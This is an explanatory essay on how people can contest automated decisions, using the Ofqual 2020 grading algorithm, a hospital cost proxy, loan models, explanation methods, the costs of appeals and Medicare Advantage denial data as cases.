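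Other pupils lost out because of choices that were sensible on average. Ofqual decided not to give schools credit for improving, partly because very few improve steadily. In an analysis of exams at 16, only 0.8% of schools improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. The decision disadvantaged pupils at schools that really were improving. The model also put more weight on teachers' grades where a school had few pupils in a subject, because statistics are unreliable for small groups. Teachers' grades were generally optimistic, so pupils in small classes were more likely to benefit.

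Ofqual reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. That figure includes pupils who dropped from a B to a C, and perhaps lost a university place, as well as pupils whose grades didn't change. According to the interim report, a "significant proportion" of grades did change. So many had to change because the share at B or above was being brought down from 65%. Returning it all the way to 51.1% would have meant moving about 14 in every 100 grades below a B, in addition to any that dropped across other boundaries. Ofqual didn't go quite that far, and the share at A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019.

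Pupils who thought their grade was too low could take an exam in the autumn or the following summer. This was recourse in Huang and Grote's terms, but it probably came too late for anyone hoping to start university that year.

Using the teachers' grades would have been unfair in a different way. Ofqual cites research finding that about half of teachers' estimates are accurate, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. Some schools are also more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out. Ofqual acknowledged that any method would give some pupils the wrong grade.

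The policy ended in August. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), dated 20 August, gave guidance following a decision to issue the teachers' grades, or the calculated grades where these were higher. The share of A-level grades at A* therefore had to be at least the 13.9% that the teachers had proposed, although Ofqual had called the teachers' results as a whole "implausibly high". Pupils didn't have to prove that their grades were wrong, because the authorities had stopped insisting on the usual distribution. Some of the harm fell on people who took their exams in other years and would compete with the 2020 pupils for jobs and university places.

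### A bad proxy or a bad goal

People usually attribute the health algorithm's problems to a mistake by a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients and didn't realise that cost was a poor measure of illness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the healthcare system may simply have wanted to save money. In that case there was nothing wrong with cost as a proxy, and the objection should be to the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme aimed at least partly to reduce costs, and they call the choice of target reasonable for that reason.

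The patient with expected costs of $5,000 is turned down whichever goal the hospital has, but the goal determines which argument she needs. If the hospital wants to help the sickest, she can argue that the decision doesn't serve that purpose. She needs evidence that costs don't track illness, which is hard to get, but she doesn't have to persuade the hospital to change its goal. If the hospital wants to save money, the same evidence doesn't help her. The hospital can agree that she is just as ill as the patient it admitted and reply that her expected costs are too low. She then has to appeal to rules the hospital didn't choose, such as discrimination law or the conditions attached to its public funding.

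Operators seldom admit to an unattractive goal, so it can be hard to know which argument to make, but their response to evidence offers a clue. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the findings and began working on a new target, which suggests that the original choice was a mistake. If an operator keeps its target after seeing comparable evidence, the target is probably closer to its real goal than it has admitted, although the expense of rebuilding the system could also explain why it has not changed the target.

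Contesting the proxy can be worthwhile even if the hospital's only goal is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, programmes like this one reduce costs mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have a good reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. In the experiment, this change alone increased the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

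The A-level case involved both kinds of complaint. A pupil who would have done much better than her school's past pupils could object to the proxy, because Ofqual wanted to give her the grade she would have achieved, and her school's history was a poor guide to it. Someone who thought that pupils shouldn't get lower grades to keep national results stable during a pandemic was objecting to the goal. No improvement to the model would have satisfied that person, because any method that produced the usual distribution would have lowered a great many of the teachers' grades.

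Ofqual had consulted on its aims, and 89% of respondents agreed with them. A smaller majority, 54%, agreed with giving more weight to statistics than to teachers' grades. An aim such as fairness between schools is probably easier to support before anyone knows which pupils it will disadvantage.

### Would a better target solve the problem?

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that biases of this kind can be fixed with better targets and without new statistical techniques. The 84% reduction is good evidence for this. The patient with expected costs of $5,000 would also benefit from a target that measured illness, because she would get the same score as the patient who was admitted at $8,000.

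But a different target would leave out different people. If the hospital counts chronic conditions, a patient with one devastating illness ranks below a patient with three mild ones. This proxy includes the right things with the wrong weights. The hospital could combine several measures, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

Even a tool built to assess need directly can miss it. Many American cities have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that people complete with a caseworker, to decide who should get scarce housing support first. Liu and colleagues report that evaluations found worse outcomes for certain groups and signs that the questionnaire failed to capture some people's full vulnerability. Its developer eventually announced that cities should stop using it.

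A target can also become worse as an organisation pursues it, even if nobody games it. Neth explains this with a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose two things, x and y, matter equally, but the organisation can measure only x. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. An organisation that maximises x will put all its resources into it and end up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both started at 2.

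The example shows that maximising a proxy can do good or harm, depending on where the organisation starts and how far the neglected things can fall. But under the model's assumptions, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Adding a measure to the proxy protects only what that measure covers. This is best read as a warning about strong pressure to improve a score, since real hospitals don't pursue a single number to the limit. Someone contesting a decision could point out that a target that was reasonable a few years ago may no longer be.

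Even a perfect measure of need might select the wrong people, which is the hardest problem for the optimistic view. The programme exists to make patients healthier, and the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones it helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems assume they are. Liu and colleagues distinguish a policy that selects people with a high risk of a bad outcome without help from one that selects people whose risk would fall substantially with help.

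One example is supervised release, which allows defendants to stay out of jail before trial under certain conditions. For a time, Cook County in Illinois recommended supervision based on a defendant's predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime if released without it. Supervision there meant electronic monitoring. But evidence about whether supervised release works is mixed, and closer surveillance can harm defendants by catching them in technical breaches of their conditions. Monitoring could therefore harm a defendant whose high risk was predicted correctly, and checking the accuracy of the risk score wouldn't reveal this.

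Selecting people by how much they would benefit has drawbacks too. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so the operator has to estimate the benefit. It can run an experiment, or assume that past decisions were as good as random among people with the same recorded features. That assumption fails if, for example, judges relied on a defendant's manner in court, which wasn't recorded. The policy could also turn away the sickest patients because they would gain little from the programme. A policy based on need would admit them. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the neediest first, but they want operators to make that choice openly. More accurate data wouldn't settle whether to select by need or by benefit.

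## The evidence that can overturn an individual decision

A patient who complains that a hospital predicts costs instead of illness is objecting to the target. Someone else may accept the target but say the prediction is wrong about her. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an insurer that charges more to cover bright red sports cars because they have more accidents. One applicant with such a car is a highly skilled driver. The insurer can't answer her complaint with its records of other drivers, because a rule can be accurate on average and still have exceptions. But she still needs evidence about her own driving to show that she is one of them.

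### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that operators shouldn't presume that a rule suits someone just because it is accurate overall. Before making a decision that harms a person, the operator should take care to rule out that she is an exception, and take more care the greater the harm. A cursory check is enough if little is at stake, but if the harm could be severe, the operator should presume that she is an exception until it has good reason to think otherwise.

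Cen and Raghavan point out that builders usually choose a model by an average, such as its average error over past borrowers. Common measures of performance, such as accuracy, are averages too, so a model can do well on all of them and still misjudge one person. Human rules of thumb also have exceptions, but Cen and Raghavan think software makes the problem worse. If many employers use the same hiring software, they may all reject a person it underrates, whereas different recruiters make different mistakes. The exceptions are also hard to foresee, since adding a single record to the training data can sometimes change a model's predictions completely.

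A model might fail for someone because people like her are rare in the training data, or because it is too simple to capture the pattern that applies to her. The operator may be using the model on a population other than the one it was trained on, as a British court would be if it used a model trained on American cases. Or the model's features may not include the fact that sets her apart. For example, a computer science department that judges applicants only by their undergraduate subject and grades will miss a good candidate who studied something else and then worked in the field.

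American courts have dealt with a similar problem in criminal sentencing. Some states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes, partly to make sentences more consistent. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence. Cen and Raghavan want operators to apply the same idea to statistical rules, with less scrutiny where less is at stake.

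Collecting more facts about each person helps only up to a point. A model that judges a patient by comparing her with similar past patients will find fewer matches as it considers more facts. Some uncertainty will also remain no matter how much the operator knows. A student's results at college, for example, depend partly on which friends she makes there and whether she takes a part-time job. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. No facts available at birth could make that prediction certain enough to justify confinement. They therefore ask operators to weigh the harm a decision would do against how much the rule takes into account and how uncertain it is.

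A person can invoke the right to be an exception without proving that the decision was mistaken. A defendant jailed before trial could never prove that her detention was a mistake, because she can't show that she would have turned up to court if released. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate everyone's right to be an exception, even though it would get some sentences right. An operator that takes all reasonable care can make a mistake without violating the right.

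Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The affected person begins by showing that the operator didn't properly consider harm, uncertainty or her individual circumstances. The operator can reply that it couldn't have changed the decision without spending a great deal or doing disproportionate harm to others. She can still win if she proposes an alternative that avoids these problems.

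### Objections to the right

If people don't have to prove a mistake, anyone who dislikes a decision might claim to be an exception. Cen and Raghavan reply that the right is to proper consideration and doesn't guarantee a favourable result. This answers the objection but limits what the person can win. A lender that took too little care over an applicant may still have made the correct decision, so the natural remedy is to reconsider her application rather than approve it.

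*When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a more basic difficulty raised by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, which is that nobody can predict a person's behaviour without comparing her to other people. If the owner of the red sports car installs a device that records her driving, the insurer still has to compare her recordings with those of other drivers, so she has only persuaded it to use a group more similar to her. Schauer also thinks that operators may ignore relevant information if collecting it would cost more than it is worth. The chapter replies that people can often volunteer information cheaply, and that the operator may weigh costs and benefits differently than they do.

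Cen and Raghavan can accept Schauer's main point, because they don't ask operators to stop relying on averages. A more serious problem is that they leave open how to measure harm, and the standard of care depends on it. The applicant with a 0.76 probability of repaying falls below the lender's threshold of 0.80. Refusing her harms her, and the lender is far from certain that she would default, so the right seems to favour approving her. But the lender loses an average of $200 per loan to people like her, and could say that this is too expensive. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how much weight her interests should have, and they have no weight in the lender's objective.

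The right would also change who has to prove what. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the sentencing court had consulted a risk score. The scoring method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information about him in the report containing the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this placed an enormous burden on him. He could have found a false detail by checking the information, but he couldn't have learned that way whether the score suited his case.

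### Arkansas and the missing field

Sometimes a person knows why her case is an exception but has no way to enter that information into the system. According to The Markup (2020), nurses in Arkansas used to visit applicants for state-funded home care and decide how many hours of help each needed. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm that calculated the hours from a survey. Under this system, an assessor recorded an amputee as having no foot problems.

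The usual remedy of correcting the record would not have helped the amputee, because the answer was literally true. Asking to see the file would have revealed no error, and entering the same answer again would have produced the same number of hours. A more sensible assessor might have ticked "yes", but a form is incomplete if it works only when assessors give false answers.

The amputee could have explained the gap in the survey in one sentence, but the system also had a fault that no one could have found by checking their own answers. Many people's hours fell drastically as soon as the state introduced the algorithm, in several cases because of an error. The Markup reports that Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and that advocates discovered during the case that the company implementing the tool had made a mistake.

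Proof of a missing foot should persuade a reviewer that the amputee needs more help than the survey suggests, but it can't settle how much help the state should pay for. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, notes that rising demand for home care has led states to look for new ways to contain costs.

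### What explanations of a model can prove

Someone refused by a machine-learning model often doesn't know which facts mattered. Researchers have developed ways to explain a decision by changing the inputs and observing what happens to the output, without examining the inside of the model. Three common methods are:

- **Counterfactual explanations** describe a similar application that would have received a different decision, such as one with an income $5,000 higher.
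- **LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, runs many slightly altered versions of the application through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the weights indicate whether each feature raises or lowers the score for applications like this one.
- **Anchors** looks for a short list of conditions that almost always produce the same decision for similar applications, such as "income below $20,000 and two missed payments".

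An applicant can check the explanation against common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records. It refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved his chances, which seems absurd because a larger loan should be harder to repay. The model fit its training data too closely and was right for only 68% of applicants in a test. Approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 people in the records were good risks.

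Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between common sense and any of these three explanations shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. The error may concern somebody slightly different from her, so the conflict does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

In one of their examples, applicants differ in a single feature x, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is also the true probability that they repay. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people only if x is above 0.5. But its model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

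The model refuses an applicant at 0.20. A counterfactual explanation tells her that it would have approved her at 0.26.

| | The applicant | The counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Feature x | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True probability of repaying | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The applicant is right that two such similar people should get the same decision. But the model's error is that it would approve someone at 0.26, so correcting it would leave her refusal in place.

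LIME can provide even weaker evidence. In the same example, the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, but LIME would show that the model's estimates fall across this range as x increases, when they should rise. An applicant at 0.6 would have evidence that the estimates near her are wrong, even though every decision near her is right. A conflict with Anchors can show that some nearby decision is wrong, but like a counterfactual, it doesn't establish that the person's own decision is wrong.

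All of this relies on common sense, which is sometimes wrong. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income doesn't always make repayment more likely. And since most models make some errors, showing that a model made one in a similar case is weak evidence about any particular decision.

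### When the explanation itself is enough

A counterfactual is much more useful if it shows that a decision depended on something the operator wasn't allowed to consider. Huang and Grote imagine an employer that rejects a candidate, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, but also if he were white and otherwise the same. Kenji's complaint is that his race affected the decision. The second counterfactual is direct evidence of that, so he doesn't have to prove that the employer underestimated how well he would do the job.

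Most cases need more than this. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers that used personality tests rejected him for low-skill service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Even if a counterfactual had shown that a better test score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his condition explained the score and wasn't relevant to the work. Reports from previous jobs could help, because they indicated that the disorder hadn't affected his performance. Another candidate with the same score and counterfactual but worse reports might have no case.

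Kenji and Behm could both appeal to discrimination law. If a person's only complaint is that the operator misjudged her, she needs evidence that the decision was wrong by the operator's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds that are stronger than the explanations above: wrong facts, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant evidence that the model didn't use.

### Wrong facts

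A credit history may list the same debt twice, or a lender may have mistaken the court records of someone with the same name for the applicant's. If the applicant can prove the correct facts and the model would have approved her on them, the lender would find it hard to defend the refusal without questioning the model it uses to judge everyone else.

Finding the mistake can be harder than proving it. Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio, would notice the error if a counterfactual explanation mentioned that ratio, but it might mention her savings instead. Huang and Grote therefore think the bank should show her its record and ask whether it is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether correcting the record would change the decision. An accurate correction that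 raised an applicant's probability of repaying from 0.76 to 0.79 would not change it, because the threshold is 0.80.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Building a model involves choices that have no right answer, such as the random numbers the computer uses to start training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If a lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others, an applicant who was refused could argue that the decision was partly a matter of luck.

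Suppose a lender trains 20 models in the same way, varying only these choices. Fourteen would refuse the applicant and six would approve her. If refusing her is correct, six of the 20 models are wrong about her. If approving her is correct, 14 are wrong. So at least six out of 20, or 0.30, must be wrong whichever decision is correct. More generally, Freiesleben and colleagues show that the probability of an error is at least

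min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse).

The formula uses shares of all the models the lender's process could have produced, so 20 models give only an estimate, which tends to be slightly too low. The result also assumes that the lender has the applicant's details right.

The figure of 0.30 is a lower limit on the probability that a model drawn at random from the lender's process would get her case wrong. It is not the probability that this refusal was wrong, because the lender has already drawn its model, and that model refused her. If refusing her is correct, the lender made the right decision, and the only errors are those of the six models it didn't use. Which decision is correct can't be determined by counting the models.

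Freiesleben and colleagues think disagreement between models can alone justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong for a split of 14 to six, since a lender could reasonably follow the majority. Disagreement is a better reason to review the case, particularly if the models are evenly divided.

The spread of the estimates matters too. If all 20 are between 0.78 and 0.82, the lender's expected gain or loss from approving her is at most $100, so it can give her the benefit of the doubt at little expected cost. If they range from 0.50 to 0.95, the lender knows very little about people like her and has more to gain from asking for more information.

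Agreement among the models is much less informative. If all 20 models refuse her, the lower limit is zero, but they could all be wrong because they learned from the same misleading records. The operator might also choose models that it knows will agree, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models to be a random sample, chosen without regard to the features of the person contesting the decision.

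### Evidence the model did not use

A student whose professor accuses her of cheating can show handwritten notes and early drafts. These might clear her even if software had correctly flagged her work based on the data it had. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, meaning evidence that changes the correct decision without showing that the system made any mistake with the features it had. They support the idea with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

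They also argue that an ideal model with more evidence makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than one with less. This is true if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the threshold is one half, but not always for a lender with a threshold of 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.84 probability of repaying. The lender approves them all and 16 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 0.90 probability of repaying and the other 50 have a 0.78 probability. The lender now approves only the first 50, of whom 5 default, and rejects 39 people who would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 16 to 44.

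| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 16 | 5 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid | 0 | 39 |
| Total wrong decisions | 16 | 44 |
| Expected profit | $20,000 | $25,000 |

The evidence has made the lender better off but nearly tripled the number of wrong decisions. Extra evidence that is free to collect can't reduce the expected profit of a lender that uses it properly. But profit is the lender's standard, and 39 people who would have repaid have lost their loans.

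New evidence may still be an individual applicant's best hope of overturning a decision. Suppose the applicant whose estimated probability of repaying is 0.76 has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, but the application form asked only about her current income. If the contract raises that probability to 0.85, the lender can expect to make $250 by approving her.

The lender's model can't calculate how much weight the contract should have, so the applicant has to explain why the contract makes repayment more likely, and a reviewer has to decide whether it makes enough difference to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think the lender should be especially willing to listen if its model performs poorly or is very uncertain about her.

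Recognising the right evidence can also take expertise. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He receives a counterfactual explanation that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so it is reasonable for the model to link the two. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. His diagnosis is good evidence that the link doesn't apply to him, but he can use it only if he understands how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

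Some people who would prove the operator wrong have no evidence to offer. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant who looks certain to default and then wins the lottery. He would have repaid the loan, but he had no way to contest the refusal because nobody could have known about the win when the lender refused him.

### Starting a review and overturning a decision

The evidence a person needs depends on whether she is asking for a review or asking for the decision to be overturned. Huang and Grote's standard is lower for the first than for the second, and what meets each standard will vary with the law and practice in each field. For the refused loan applicant, a reasonable version might look like this.

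| Evidence | Enough to start a review? | Enough to overturn the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| She would have been approved for a slightly larger loan | Perhaps | No |
| She would have been approved if only her race were different | Yes | Possibly, depending on the law |
| The income on file is wrong | Yes | Yes, if the correct income takes her above 0.80 |
| Six of 20 equally good models would approve her | Yes | Not without further evidence |
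| She has a contract for a better-paid job | Yes | Yes, if it takes her above 0.80 |

The lower standard matters because the lender holds most of the evidence. An applicant can find her own payslip, but she can't train 20 models on the lender's data. If she had to prove her whole case before anyone would look at it, she could rarely succeed unless she found a factual error. Under the lower standard, she only has to raise a serious doubt, and the lender must then investigate.

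Overturning decisions on the same basis would be unfair. The strange counterfactual in the example at 0.20 and 0.26 might be a good reason to examine the model, but approving the applicant because of it would add a second mistake. A low standard for starting reviews also means more reviews, which someone has to pay for.

### A limited number of questions

Operators usually decide which explanation to provide, and they may have reasons to choose an unhelpful one. An employer could tell Kenji only that he needed another year of experience. This would be true, and useful if he wanted to apply again, but it wouldn't reveal that his race had made a difference. Most counterfactuals are designed for recourse, so they focus on things people can change rather than the fixed traits, such as race, that evidence of discrimination usually involves.

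Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people test several questions of their own on the model. Kenji could ask what would have happened if he were white, and Behm could ask about his personality test. They would no longer depend on the operator to guess what they suspected and be candid about it.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a woman suspects that an employer's model used her race, sex and age against her. Huang and Grote point out that testing each feature separately could miss this. A model might reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. She therefore has to test seven combinations: three single changes, three pairs and one change to all three features. With n features, the number is 2ⁿ − 1, so ten features would require 1,023 questions, assuming each feature has only one alternative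 value. If each of her three features had four alternatives, there would be 5³ − 1, or 124, combinations.

The operator can't allow unlimited questions, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. If it allowed five, the woman couldn't test even the seven simplest combinations. She could start with the explanations she found most plausible, or spread her questions across different kinds of features. Either way, she might miss the combination that mattered, so five answers that showed nothing unusual wouldn't prove that the employer had treated her fairly.

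A person contesting a decision may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache. The patient knows more than anyone about her own life but may not realise which part of it is causing the pain. They suggest providing case workers who have legal and statistical knowledge and could learn from earlier cases which questions tend to uncover errors. Operators could also publish short descriptions of their models that list the most influential features.

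Case workers would probably help most people more than a few extra questions would, since someone like Yaojun needs help understanding the answer as well as getting it. They would also be expensive, and Huang and Grote don't claim that every operator should employ them or say how much cost is tolerable. They conclude only that a counterfactual explanation alone is not a cheap substitute for this kind of support.

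### Better evidence for the same objective

A payslip, disagreement among models and a job contract all help the loan applicant because they are relevant to whether her probability of repaying is above 0.80, but not to whether the lender should require 0.80 or consider anything besides repayment. A letter proving that she urgently needs the money can't overturn the decision, and it may lower the estimate if it suggests that she is in financial trouble.

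The patient with expected healthcare costs of $5,000 is in a worse position. If the hospital trained 20 equally good models to predict costs, they might all put her below the $7,000 threshold, and evidence of her long journey to a specialist would probably lower her predicted costs. The strongest evidence available to her would therefore only confirm the hospital's decision.

Discrimination law gives Kenji a standard that his employer didn't choose, and Cen and Raghavan's right would make operators consider the harm they do. A lender that took this harm seriously might accept a lower probability of repayment when a refusal would hurt the applicant badly, but it would still be predicting repayment. Similarly, a hospital that became more cautious about turning patients away would still be ranking them by cost.

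## Cost and gaming as reasons to restrict challenges

A payslip can overturn a loan refusal only if the lender agrees to look at it, and the lender's objective may give it reasons not to. An operator that measures success by money saved or cases closed has a reason to discourage appeals, because each one takes staff time and may undo a saving. An operator that relies on a proxy may worry that people who know how the scoring works will raise their scores without changing what the proxy is meant to measure, and so keep the scoring secret from everyone, including people with good grounds for a challenge.

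### What an appeal costs the operator

The refused loan applicant is fairly lucky in that her lender wants good borrowers, so correcting the income on her file earns it an expected $200. But suppose each review costs $100 and only one in four uncovers an error like hers. The lender would then spend $400 to gain $200, so looking for errors would lose it money even though it doesn't profit from them.

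An insurer or a benefits agency can profit from its errors. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Each refusal saves $500 and each review costs $100. Assume that only wrongly refused people appeal and that they all win. Each appeal then costs the agency $600, because it has to pay $500 for the claim and $100 for the review.

| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | Claims paid after appeal | Cost of reviews | What the agency keeps from its errors |
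|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $5,000 | $470,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 100% | $500,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |

The agency's wrongful refusals save it money unless more than 83% of the people wrongly refused appeal. If managers are judged on net savings, a longer appeal form that cuts the share who appeal from 50% to 5% looks like a $270,000 improvement, even if nobody at the agency wants to profit from its errors.

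The problem arises because the agency counts money it owed people as savings. If it left that money out of its objective, each appeal would cost it only the $100 review. Reviewing all 1,000 wrong refusals would cost $100,000, far less than the $4.5 million it saves on the 9,000 correct ones. Some correctly refused people would appeal too, and if all 10,000 refused people did, the reviews would cost $1 million.

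The agency can also use appeals to find out where its system is going wrong. If the 1,000 errors have a common cause, like the mistake that cut people's care hours in Arkansas, the first 50 appeals might be enough to find it. An agency that wanted to pay the right people would then reopen the other 950 cases, while one that wanted to maximise savings would pay the 50 and leave the rest alone. Appeals can't reveal every kind of error, though, because people who receive money by mistake rarely complain.

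### Whether contestability cancels the savings

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that operators can't have both the efficiency that developers promise and adequate ways to contest decisions. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. They chose eight that were still in use, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to study, and listed each one's target and the decisions it informs.

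| System | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court | Release or bail before trial |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care, or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success in the job | Whether to interview or hire |
| Navigate | Staying enrolled or graduating | Whether to offer a student help |
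| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | An assessment of high suicide risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Who joins a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Death, or the policy lapsing | Whether to insure someone's life, and at what price |

They then tested each system against seven objections:

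1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target may not match what the operator cares about.
3. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system judges.
4. Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately.
5. Technical fixes can't remove differences in performance between groups.
6. Adequate contestability undercuts the promised efficiency.
7. People change their behaviour in response to the system.

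Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. They chose the systems partly for how much harm they could do, so the result may not hold for predictive optimisation in general. Some of the evidence is also weak. For Velogica, it was partial or circumstantial on every objection, and they think this may be because some developers disclose so little.

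Their argument about contestability starts from the fact that every system makes mistakes. To challenge a mistake, a person needs an explanation of the decision, access to her data, details of the model, and someone who can review and correct the result. All of this takes staff, but developers market these systems as a way to need fewer staff. Upstart claimed that it fully automated 73% of its loans, and Velogica's developer claimed that fewer than 5% of applications needed a human underwriter. None of the eight systems seemed to offer satisfactory ways to contest a decision. Wrong criminal records had led to wrong COMPAS scores, but defendants couldn't change or challenge the records COMPAS used.

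Whether appeals cancel the savings from automation depends on how many people appeal and what each appeal costs. Suppose a decision costs $5 when software makes it and $100 when an official does. If 10% of people appeal and an official reviews each case for $100, the average cost per decision rises to only $15. If each appeal costs $500, because someone has to explain a complicated model and consider new evidence, the average is $55, and the saving disappears once 19% of people appeal.

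An accurate system should attract fewer justified appeals, so its operator can afford to handle them well. Wang and colleagues would reply that these systems aren't accurate, because so much of what happens to people is unpredictable. This is a good reply to developers who promise accuracy, but unpredictability doesn't necessarily lead to successful appeals. Out of every 100 applicants scored at 0.76, the lender refuses 76 good borrowers, none of whom can prove that they would have repaid.

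Operators can also make appeals cheaper by using simpler models. According to Wang and colleagues, the credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models performed only slightly better than simple ones and chose the simple ones because people could interpret them. The objection is therefore strongest against complicated models and against estimates of savings that leave out the cost of appeals, but it doesn't show that every contestable system is inefficient.

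### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best data on how rarely people appeal come from American health insurance. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, and under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the cover. Almost all members need prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning the insurer must agree beforehand to cover them.

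KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses figures that insurers must report to the government. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. That is roughly 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

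Denial and reversal rates varied a lot between companies. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials that people appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%. The data don't show which treatments insurers denied or whether software was involved, so they are evidence about appeals in general and not about algorithms.

A reversal rate covers only the denials people appealed, so a rate of four in five doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. Suppose people appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and reviewers reverse 80, and assume the reviewers got all 100 cases right. Depending on how many of the 900 unreviewed denials were also wrong, the total is between 80 and 980, or 8% to 98% of all denials. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives a range from about 9% to 98%.

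People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure towards the bottom of the range. But very ill people may give up however strong their case is. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the reversal rate stayed above 80%. If only the strongest cases had reached appeal in 2019, the reversal rate should have fallen as more people appealed, so this is weak evidence that many unappealed denials would also have been reversed. However, the mix of patients and treatments may have changed.

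A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake, either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The insurer could then have been right to refuse based on what it had, even though the patient had to wait. The error rate could therefore be even lower than 9%.

An operator that wanted to know its error rate could review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If reviewers examined 100 of the 900 and found 20 wrong, the best estimate would be 180 errors in that group. Adding the 80 already found gives 260, or 26% of all refusals, with a margin of error from about 20% to 34%. The review would have a modest cost, but an operator that profits from its errors has little reason to pay for it.

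### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth is also being sued over software called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used it to deny Medicare Advantage members nursing facility care after hospital stays, in breach of their insurance agreements. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, part of the same group, called it a guide to the help a patient may need and said the lawsuit had no merit, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's.

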